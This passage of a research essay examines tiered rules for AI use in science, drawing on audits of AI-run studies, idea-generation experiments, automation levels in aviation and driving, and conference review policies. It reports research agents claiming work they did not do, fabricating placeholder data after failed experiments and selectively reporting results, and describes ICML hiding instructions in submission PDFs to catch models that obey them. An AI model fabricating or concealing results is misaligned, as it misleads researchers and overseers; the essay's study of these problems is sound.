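| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) gives later figures from the same research group: 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the other records.

Part of this gap follows from how the researchers built the test. Some faults were rare, so they planted them. For example, they created data leakage by changing the code and the logs, which may leave no trace in the paper. But real faults can also leave no trace there. A paper that presents only the best of five experiments may be accurate in every sentence, with the other four recorded only in the logs.

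The auditor was also a language model, and an expert might do better with either set of records. If 100 out of 1,000 papers had a fault, this auditor, given the logs, would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 without it. Someone would then have to check almost 350 papers, fewer than a quarter of which had the fault.

Simpler checks raise fewer false alarms but can miss consistent fabrication. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that traces each number in a report back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports whose numbers didn't match their sources, but none of the 25 with consistently fabricated results. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. On scientific code, however, AI auditors flagged 36% of correct programs even after Dong had improved the instructions.

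### What newer evaluations found

Several evaluations have compared research agents' papers with the work behind them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes one, ResearchArena, in which coding agents carried out the full research process. When automated reviewers saw only the papers, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers who could also inspect the code and results found these scores too generous.

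*Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues in which most of the 114 integrity failures involved work that an agent claimed to have done but hadn't, or numbers that contradicted its own records. It also describes a test in which agents worked on the questions behind unpublished conference submissions. The agents handled the engineering well but made little scientific progress, and the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Even an honest, well-executed study can be worthless if the question or the idea is poor.

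Agents also seem to cover up failed experiments. According to *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), logs of earlier systems contain cases where agents whose experiments crashed generated placeholder data and wrote up the results as if nothing had gone wrong. The benchmark puts agents in situations where the honest response is to report that they can't finish. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* reports that 34.2% of its 231 runs failed or produced flawed output. Since the benchmark's designers built each situation to tempt the agent, the rate in ordinary research could be much lower.

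None of these figures measures the share of AI-run studies that are wrong. But the number of such studies, *N* in the expression for expected undetected harm, can grow very quickly. In February 2026, a system called FARS completed 100 papers in 228 hours, at an average cost of $1,040 each. If an expert needed eight hours to check each paper properly, checking all 100 would take 800 hours.

*FARS* (2026) describes one such check, an audit in which reviewers compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw output, looking for eight kinds of failure. These include reporting results from a more favourable set-up than the paper describes, and describing one model when the code ran a different one. Either could happen in a paper that reads perfectly well.

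### One tier, different success rates

These evaluations mostly use artificial tasks, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at work the company's own researchers give them. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without any human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Better agents may not explain the whole rise, because researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over.

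Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for users. A policy with one tier for "AI agents in research" would treat both kinds of task the same way. Many scales of autonomy would too, because in each case an agent does one bounded task for a person.

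Agents succeed more often at monitoring tasks than at serving-code tasks, but more monitoring failures can easily go unnoticed, so monitoring isn't necessarily safer. When serving code fails, it often crashes or returns obvious nonsense, but a monitoring agent that fails may simply not report a problem. Suppose agents do 100 tasks of each kind at OpenAI's success rates, and assume for illustration that people notice 90% of the serving-code failures but only 20% of the monitoring failures. About 7.5 of the 75 serving-code failures would go unnoticed, compared with about 17 of the 21 monitoring failures. These counts are rough, partly because OpenAI's failures include tasks that agents finished with some human help.

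OpenAI's researchers also have a lot to check. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If checking took a tenth as long as the agents' work, the average researcher would spend more than four and a half hours a day on it. Running time is a poor measure of how much output needs checking, but researchers in the same report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

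### Worse, more frequent or harder to see?

The evidence doesn't show that errors are more frequent in this tier than in the lower ones. GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, while the older models that summarised scientific papers overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The two studies counted different things, so these rates aren't directly comparable.

There is better evidence that errors in analysis are hard to *see*. A reader can find an invented reference with a quick search, but needs the logs to find an abandoned experiment. The difficulty depends partly on what authors submit. A journal that received the logs and code could find more of the faults, even though the AI had done just as much of the work.

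Errors in analysis are also likely to be worse, which is the best argument for putting analysis in a high tier. Data lead to results, results to claims, and claims to later papers. Kong and colleagues warn that later steps can amplify an early error, especially if AI produces plausible output without keeping the evidence behind it. One wrong choice at the start can make every later table wrong, even if the rest of the analysis is correct.

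OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it.

A long chain of steps can fail even if each step is reliable. If a study depends on 20 choices and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. An agent that runs the whole study makes all 20 choices, whereas a tool that only draws the final chart makes one. By this reasoning, handing over more of the study does create more risk.

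But the calculation assumes that nobody checks the choices along the way. A researcher who checks the data after the third step can stop an error there, whatever tier the study is in. The calculation also assumes that one wrong choice ruins the study, although many choices, such as the colours in a chart, have no effect on the result. An error in a small task near the start can do as much damage as an error in a large one. The model that labelled the manifestos did a single routine job, but the rest of the study depended on its labels.

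How long an early error goes unnoticed also depends on the field. *AutoResearch AI* considers high autonomy more credible where people can verify results quickly, as in much of computing, than where confirmation takes years or requires physical experiments. A programmer whose agent makes a bad early choice may find out within minutes, when the tests fail, but an epidemiologist who uses the same agent to analyse a ten-year health survey may not find out until another group has collected new data.

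## What goes wrong when AI proposes the ideas?

A bad idea can waste a whole study, but the study also tests the idea. If a chatbot wrongly suggests that caffeine helps people remember names, a well-run experiment will probably find no effect.

An experiment can't expose every problem, though. A model's idea may work but be taken from someone else's paper and reworded. Or it may be good and new, but so similar to the ideas other researchers get from their models that the field explores fewer ideas overall.

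### Ideas that look better than they are

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from 49 experts in language processing with ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were for new ways to prompt language models. A model rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that the style wouldn't reveal the source. Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

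The human ideas were not the experts' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 experts thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of all the ideas they had worked on. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the researchers split them into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas ranked near the top or bottom 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea on it. 24 received an idea from the AI and 19 received one from an expert. They spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

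| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects the final differences were not significant. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse. The researchers spent about 19 hours longer on the human ideas, which may have raised their scores a little.

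Reviewers of a proposal often had to assume the method would work. Six AI proposals planned to have people, such as native speakers of several languages, judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Even without those six, the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores. Most of the other weaknesses reviewers found, such as poor results, missing comparisons and high computing costs, were hard to see before anyone ran the experiments.

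Scores before the experiments were mostly a poor guide to scores afterwards. An expert who reads a proposal may therefore often miss that the idea is bad, so *m* is high at this stage. However, spending 100 hours to find out that a method doesn't work isn't an oversight failure, because the researcher has misled nobody.

That protection depends on testing the idea honestly. If one agent both proposes an idea and runs the experiments, it may report only the most favorable result, as The AI Scientist tended to do in tests by Luo and colleagues. A bad idea could then be published with evidence that looks good.

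Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about today's best models. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, most of them small or cheap. Eleven reviewers judged 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals scored only 4 points lower than the papers for presentation, but 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness and contribution but lower on feasibility and expected success.

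This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Reviewers recognised the AI proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time, which means many reviewers were not really judging blind. The human ideas had also led to finished papers, whereas researchers abandon many ideas that fail. Someone would have to repeat the 2025 experiment with the strongest current models to measure them properly.

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is much larger but doesn't fill this gap, because it ranked only ideas from AI systems. In more than 6,000 blind comparisons by 105 computer scientists, GPT-5.1 came first, but the ranking can't show whether GPT-5.1 matches an expert. *Ideation Arena* also tested 14 models as judges and found that they had particular trouble recognising infeasible ideas. *HindSight* (2026) compared AI judgements with the later impact of similar research and found that the judges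 overvalued ideas that sounded novel. An author who asks a second chatbot to pick the best of the first one's ideas may therefore choose the kind of idea that disappointed reviewers in 2025.

In some fields, ideas are becoming easy to test. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns ideas for training language models into code and runs the experiments automatically. A laboratory with such a system can try hundreds of ideas and discard the failures without spending 100 hours of a person's time on each. The system won't help a researcher whose chatbot suggests that a childhood diet prevents dementia, because testing that idea could take decades.

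### Old ideas in new words

If a model rewords a method that has worked for someone else, the method will probably work again. Experiments can therefore make a borrowed idea look better, even though they help expose bad ones.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to presume that 50 AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals from a slightly reduced version of the agent in the 2024 study. The other 14 were examples that the developers of that agent and of The AI Scientist had published.

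The experts found substantial borrowing in 12 of the 50 documents (24%), and the original papers' authors confirmed it. Counting cases where those authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. In seven of the 12 confirmed cases, the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. None of the documents acknowledged its source.

One of the documents, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", described a way to estimate how uncertain a language model's answer is. It matched a 2023 paper point for point in different words. For example, it used the name "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar the model's answers are to one another. Experts had reviewed this proposal in the 2024 study without noticing the match.

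Those reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of the 298 reviews to argue that an idea wasn't new. But they were scoring several qualities at once and had no reason to suspect a disguised copy. Their task seems to have affected what they found, even though the AI's contribution was the same.

Telling people to presume plagiarism can also lead them to find plagiarism where there is none. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the 24% includes these corrections. A more serious limitation is that the experts examined no human proposals. People also reinvent old methods, and the study can't show whether they do so less often than the agent did.

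Software did badly at finding the sources. Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested several detectors:

| Detector | Disguised papers it caught |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the original paper | 88.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching for the original | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, searching for the original | 68.5% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker (36 papers) | 0% |

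Claude could usually recognise a copy when it had both documents, so the main difficulty was finding the original. An expert who already knows the original has a big advantage that a researcher lacks when she asks a model for ideas outside her own field.

These detectors are now out of date. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) describes a newer check that caught 97% of disguised papers and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of ideas that researchers later carried out. If it did equally well on 100 real proposals, 24 of them borrowed, it would miss about one borrowed idea and reject about one original one. Real proposals may be harder to check, because every original paper in the test was in the collection being searched, while a model may have borrowed from a thesis or paper that isn't.

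Other evidence that AI ideas are original is less convincing. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), experts gave plans on AI and technology an average of 4 out of 5 for novelty. The paper presents its results as evidence that more elaborate agents plagiarise less, but it did not check the plans for similarity to earlier work. Experts had also given high novelty scores to the AI ideas in 2024.

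An author who uses AI can unknowingly publish someone else's idea. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) calls this "automated plagiarism" because the missing credit results from how the model produces text, not from anyone's intention. This can happen even when the result is correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes AI-found mathematical proofs that followed published ones line by line, down to the notation, without citing them.

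The original author loses credit, and readers can also be misled. If two papers report success with methods that look different, readers may count them as independent support for a general approach, even though the second only repeats the first. ACL's rule that authors disclose ideas that came from AI and look for earlier work addresses this problem directly. Disclosure could also prompt reviewers to search the way Gupta and Pruthi's experts did.

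### When everyone gets similar ideas

Suppose ten laboratories each test one idea, and every idea has a 10% chance of being right. If the ideas are different and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten laboratories test the same idea, that chance is 10%. The average number of successful laboratories is one in both cases, and each laboratory's choice is equally sensible, so a reviewer of any one paper would have nothing to object to.

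Models tend to repeat themselves. The agent in the 2024 study generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Using a different model may not help much. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models summaries of the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers. The models then proposed their own ideas from the same starting point.

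| Kind of idea | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the study is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| The method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

The ideas in the published papers more often replaced one faulty part of a method, or separated two things that others had confused, than the models' ideas did. When the researchers looked more closely at two models, they found that the models' ideas resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea. Letting a model reason for longer made its ideas less varied in both cases tested. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%.

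Instructing the models to find gaps across several papers may have encouraged this, but other wordings gave similar results. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because thousands of research teams with different training and equipment wrote the published papers, whereas each model answered a standard prompt once per paper. A researcher who argues with a model for a week might arrive at quite different ideas.

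The variety of an AI's ideas can depend heavily on how it is set up. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the ideas in a set differed from one another, on a scale from 0 to 100. Published papers on machine-learning systems scored 85. Proposals from a model called K2 Horizon scored 49 when its agents chose their own topics, but 83 when each agent received a different starting topic. A tiered policy would record both as idea generation. More varied ideas aren't necessarily better, though, and reviewers thought the proposals that resembled no published paper were the least likely to succeed.

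Testing can also reduce variety. Si and colleagues trained a model to propose ideas that did well in their automatic experiments. Its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it converged on simple ones. Tests that protect a laboratory from bad ideas could therefore also make its ideas more alike.

These studies show what models propose, but people can ignore the proposals. Experiments in which people work with AI are a better test of whether it changes people's ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several. Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI ideas made individual short stories better but more like one another. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a model came up with more similar ideas as a group, though each person felt more productive. Because these experiments are controlled, they can show that AI caused the change,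 at least in short creative tasks. The results may not apply to research, where a scientist has months to develop an idea, and colleagues and reviewers push her to be different.

### Has science become narrower?

The largest study of narrowing, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), covers 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. It used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers that had used AI, then mapped papers so that similar ones were close together and measured how widely random batches were spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that people were working on the same topic without building on one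 another's results.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who didn't. If AI causes even part of that advantage, each scientist has a good reason to adopt it, even if its use harms the field.

But the study provides little evidence about AI that proposes ideas. Most of its AI papers used older methods, such as neural networks that classify images, and a person presumably chose the question. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. If scientists choose questions their tools can handle, this could narrow science even without AI-generated ideas. A policy that tracked only brainstorming would miss this narrowing, because researchers would declare the AI use in each of these papers as data analysis.

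The direction of cause is also uncertain, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Areas with a lot of data may have been crowded before anyone used AI there. The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could be much narrower than the rest without noticeably narrowing science as a whole.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether the variety of topics changed over time in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began well before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences, variety appeared to drop sharply after 2022, but most of that drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard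 phrases, such as those in licensing statements and lists of author contributions.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the range of topics, but it doesn't rule out a slower or subtler effect. The researchers didn't know which papers had used AI, so they could have missed a change among a minority of authors. They also compared papers by words and technical terms. A paper that combines two methods for studying proteins shares few terms with one that combines two methods for studying galaxies, so they would probably have missed the sameness that Chen, Zhao and Cohan found.

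Journals' rules for individual authors can do little to stop a field's ideas from narrowing. *Inventing with Machines*, an editorial on information systems research, sorts AI use into three levels (copy editor, research assistant and "supercollaborator") and warns that heavy reliance on AI may push a whole field towards mainstream methods. Its main safeguards are to disclose AI use, keep records of it and check the output. An author could do all three and still propose the same idea as many others. A reviewer who read only one of those proposals would see a reasonable plan, but a funder comparing 500 applications could notice that 60 of them combine the same two methods.

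## What happens when levels are turned into rules?

Airlines wrote rules around levels of automation long before publishers wrote them around tiers of AI use. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes several airlines that gave their pilots a strict hierarchy of levels to follow. After some experience of training and flying this way, these airlines concluded that no such hierarchy exists and rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination of automation features suits the situation.

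The problem was that pilots switch the features on separately. The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and the flight management computer works out the path. If each feature is either on or off, there are eight possible combinations, but a scale that counts how many are on has only four levels. Three of the combinations have exactly one feature on, and they have no clear order. For example, a pilot who steers by hand while the autothrottle manages the speed is not clearly using more automation than one who manages the speed by hand while the autopilot steers.

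A ladder of levels also suggests dropping to the lowest level when something goes wrong. Some airlines told confused pilots to switch off all the automatic flight systems until they had sorted out the problem. The working group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it could be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on, so that the pilot has less to do by hand. The group also observed that managing the automation could distract pilots from managing the flight path. Similarly, an author wondering whether her request counts as "editing" or "drafting" may be distracted from the sentence itself.

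This evidence comes mainly from interviews, and the report doesn't give the number of airlines that dropped their ladders or any sign that flights became safer afterwards. Some other airlines required pilots to use the highest level of automation possible for the circumstances. Still, the airlines that dropped their ladders had good reason to want one that worked, and they gave it up after using it. Engineers who automate oil drilling seem to have had a similar experience. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop where a speaker said his technical group had discussed levels of automation over five or six meetings. The speaker asked whether anyone was finding the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

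### Six levels of driving

Car makers and regulators have kept their levels. The six in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering association, are probably the best known in any field:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing continuous, though it may give warnings or brake in an emergency | Drives |
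| 1 | Steers or controls the speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | Takes over if the car asks or something obviously breaks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in limited conditions and handles its own failures | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typical driver could drive | Nothing while the system is on |

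Levels 2 and 3 have a supervision problem. At level 2 the car may do all the steering and braking for an hour while the driver watches for things it can't recognise. Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of monitoring. A level 3 driver is allowed to look away from the road but has to be ready to take over, so she may not know what is happening around the car when she has to start driving.

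The American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has studied what drivers do at level 2. After a month with Volvo's system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. In a later study of the same system, 29 volunteers were distracted for 30% of the time they used it, according to CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*. Another 14 people drove more than 19,300 km with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every five kilometres. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel.

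A nudge of the steering wheel can meet the car's attention check, but it doesn't show that the driver has looked at the road. Some drivers did other things while following the systems' attention rules, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Similarly, an author could tick a box to confirm that she has checked the AI's output without having checked it. The groups of drivers were small, though, and these figures measure attention rather than crashes. Some drivers may have chosen to look away on quiet stretches of road.

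None of this behaviour changes the level. SAE International defines a level by the role that the system's design expects the driver to play, so a level 2 system stays at level 2 whether its driver is watching the road or reading messages. The manufacturer assigns the level, and nobody measures it. The standard also treats the levels as names for different arrangements rather than as a ranking, and it doesn't allow fractions. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) nevertheless reports that car makers are concentrating on in-between "Level 2+" systems, which mimic level 3 performance. A driver could easily think the plus sign means that she may relax.

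The scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking, some lane-keeping aids and warnings, because they don't drive the car continuously. A level 0 car with excellent emergency braking might be safer than a level 2 car with an inattentive driver, but nobody could tell that from their levels. Jamieson and Skraaning wonder how well a scheme with this gap can guide design and regulation.

Levels do help to settle who is responsible. More than 70% of new passenger cars in China have level 2 systems, and *Economic Daily*'s *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* ("Driver assistance is not self-driving", 2026) describes two recent convictions there. One driver had set his car to 110 km/h and was looking at his phone when it killed a man who had just rescued someone from an overturned van. The court sentenced the driver to 21 months in prison. The other driver's level 2 system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles,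 and his car killed a man who had gone to put out a warning triangle. That driver received a suspended sentence of 11 months.

Neither driver watched the road, though both had a duty to. The newspaper blames car makers who advertise "hands-free driving" and notes that drivers come to trust a system after a series of smooth trips. Publishers hold authors responsible for AI errors, as drivers are for watching the road. This makes it clear who is to blame for a false result, which is useful, but it may do little to lower *m*, the chance that the author misses the error.

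The levels have also given engineers, lawyers and journalists a shared vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credits the standard with establishing common terms, and notes that it later expanded to recognise human roles. SAE International calls its levels descriptive and sets no requirements through them, but hopes they will help lawmakers decide what a rule covers. Publishers could defend tiers of AI use on the same grounds.

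### "Abandon the use of levels"

In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels and concluded that they were not much help to people designing drones and other unmanned systems.

One of the task force's reasons was that levels made developers concentrate on the machine. Developers set themselves milestones such as "the computer can now do this function" and paid too little attention to what the operator and the computer could achieve together. The task force thought the resulting systems handled unexpected situations badly and needed extra staff to make up for their shortcomings.

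It also argued that one system can be at several levels at once. If a drone flies itself between points on a map while a person decides where to aim its camera, it has high autonomy for navigation and low autonomy for the search, and an average of the two would describe neither task accurately. The division of work also changes during a mission. The drone might take off by itself, need close control when the target moves, and then fly home alone.

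The task force traced part of the confusion to popular versions of Sheridan's early work, the source of the ten-level scale. Sheridan wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment, but others treated the levels as a sequence of goals, each harder than the one before.

The task force proposed that, instead of using levels, designers state who does each function in each phase of a mission and at each rank from vehicle operator to commander. It also proposed that they state what they are giving up. For example, a system that follows a plan very efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer fits the situation.

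Not all of this applies to research. The board was advising people who build systems and wanted the military to use more autonomy, whereas journal editors don't build the AI systems that authors use. The board also relied on reviews and briefings, and did not test whether projects without levels turned out better. Its proposed framework is much harder to fill in than a tier, which an author can name in one line. But the points about several levels at once and changing roles apply directly to research. An author may have a model choose her statistical test in March and correct her commas in June, and a single label for the paper would hide one of these uses.

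### What researchers say they do

A rule about tiers depends on authors to know which tier they used and to report it. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, gives the results of an Oxford University Press (OUP) survey of more than 2,600 researchers around the world:

| Finding | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Unclear about which AI use to disclose | 74% |
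| Keep records of their AI use during research | 36% |
| Worry that disclosure will make others think less of their work | 44% |
| Trust AI outputs | 20% |
| Always cross-check AI outputs for reliability | 80% |

An author who keeps no record of her AI use has to work out her tier from memory, perhaps a year later. If she is also unsure of the rule and afraid of the consequences, she has little reason to choose the higher tier. Nearly half of the authors surveyed did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'not fully disclosing' AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). One respondent admitted to making AI use undetectable because they were unsure what to disclose.

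Some of the researchers who keep no records may not use AI, since 35% of those in the arts and humanities never do. But the confusion about the rules is hard to dismiss. OUP has updated its guidelines and now expects authors to be open about any significant use of AI, but they still have to decide what is significant.

The finding that 80% always cross-check AI outputs is the most reassuring in the survey and the hardest to interpret. In a Boeing survey that the FAA working group cites, 99% of pilots called monitoring and cross-checking important skills. Yet observers on ordinary flights found that crews commonly skipped parts of the required check of their entries in the flight management computer. Crews could be rated as high performers just for doing what the procedure required.

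The pilots had good reason to expect that skipping checks would not lead to trouble. The stored data were nearly always right, and the observers rarely saw a skipped check cause a problem. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion". The working group doubted that stricter procedures would help, because crews skipped checks most when they were busy, and urging them to check did not give them more time. These field observations support the explanation of complacency from laboratory research.

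The two surveys asked different questions. Pilots said that checking is important, which doesn't mean they do it every time, while most of the researchers said that they always check. The invented references in published papers don't disprove the researchers' claim, because so few papers contain any that the fifth of researchers who don't always check could have produced them all.

Even if the 80% is accurate, it is a poor guide to how many errors authors miss. Suppose that 80% of authors check everything and catch 60% of the errors, while the rest check nothing. Authors would then miss 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 52% of the errors. The 60% is invented but not absurd, since many students in the experiment on medication alerts opened the right page and still missed the danger.

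### A ban that organisers could enforce

Conferences have tried to find out what people do, instead of relying on what they report. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two sets of rules for reviewers in 2026, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the paper and related work | Prohibited | Allowed |
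| Polishing a review that the reviewer wrote | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Finding strengths and weaknesses, or suggesting key points | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Writing the review | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The organisers had sent a survey to 500 earlier reviewers, but only 74 replied. Of those, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rules. Authors could require Policy A for their papers. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers assigned Policy A only to those who had chosen it or accepted either policy.

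To catch violations of the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of every submission telling language models to include two particular phrases in the review. A person reading the paper would not see them. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, which allows more than 14 billion pairs. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001, and a person also inspected every flagged review.

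*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML requires each submission to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 had this role. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to these 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews.

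The true number of violations was almost certainly higher than the 795 detected. In tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. At a rate of 80%, 795 detections would imply about 1,000 reviews by people who gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer. Reviewers who rewrote the answer in their own words could also avoid detection, as could anyone who had heard about the trick, which was public for almost the whole review period.

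The organisers made clear that the penalties were not a judgement of the quality of the reviews or of anyone's intentions. A reviewer who read the paper closely and had a model tidy her notes broke Policy A, although Policy B allowed the same conduct. Penalising this makes sense for a rule that protects trust, because the reviewers had promised to follow it and authors had relied on that promise. But we can't tell from the number of violations how many reviews contained serious errors.

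The ban was enforceable because any trace of AI use was evidence of a violation. Policy B is closer to a system of tiers, and the same evidence would mean much less under it. If a reviewer gives a model the PDF and her own draft to polish, the hidden phrases could appear in her review even though every judgement in it is hers. The organisers recognised beforehand that allowing polishing would rule out certain detection tools, and they conceded that parts of the policy were "not realistically enforceable". They allowed polishing anyway because about 70% of the reviewers they surveyed expected to use AI for it, and about 40% said that a ban on writing help would hamper them.

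### From a comma to an argument

Authors can run into the same problem as Policy B reviewers within a few minutes. A researcher might ask a chatbot to correct the grammar of this sentence in her draft: "Caffeine have no clear effect on memory for names in our sample of 40 student." The chatbot changes "have" to "had" and "student" to "students". This is language help, the lowest step on ACL's ladder.

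Next she asks it to make the sentence read better. It returns "Caffeine did not improve students' memory for names." This is smoother, but it leaves out the word "clear" and the sample size. Some publishers would want her to disclose a substantive change like this, but it is unclear whether ACL would.

She then finds that the paragraph ends abruptly and asks the chatbot for a better link to the next one. It adds, "Regular coffee drinkers may have developed a tolerance that hid any benefit." She asked only for a smoother ending, but this sentence is a new explanation of her result, so she is now near the top of the ladder.

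| Change | What the author can tell | What the editor can tell | What a text detector can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Which words changed | Nothing | Very little |
| Rephrasing | That the wording changed, but perhaps not the claim | Nothing without the earlier draft | Perhaps that a model chose the words |
| New argument | That a sentence is new, if she notices it | That the paper offers an explanation | Perhaps that a model chose the words |

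The author knows most about how she used the chatbot, but she can't reliably judge the tier from her requests, because the chatbot's answers determined it. If she remembers the session as "help with the writing", she will honestly report the lowest tier. By the time she submits the paper, she may also believe that the tolerance idea was hers. Levels are easier to track in a car, even when they change several times in one trip, because the driver has to switch on a feature and the manufacturer has assigned a level to each one. A chatbot user types every kind of request into the same box, so no switch marks a change of tier.

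The editor sees only the finished paper. If she asked for the earlier drafts, she could see that the explanation was added between two versions, but not where it came from.

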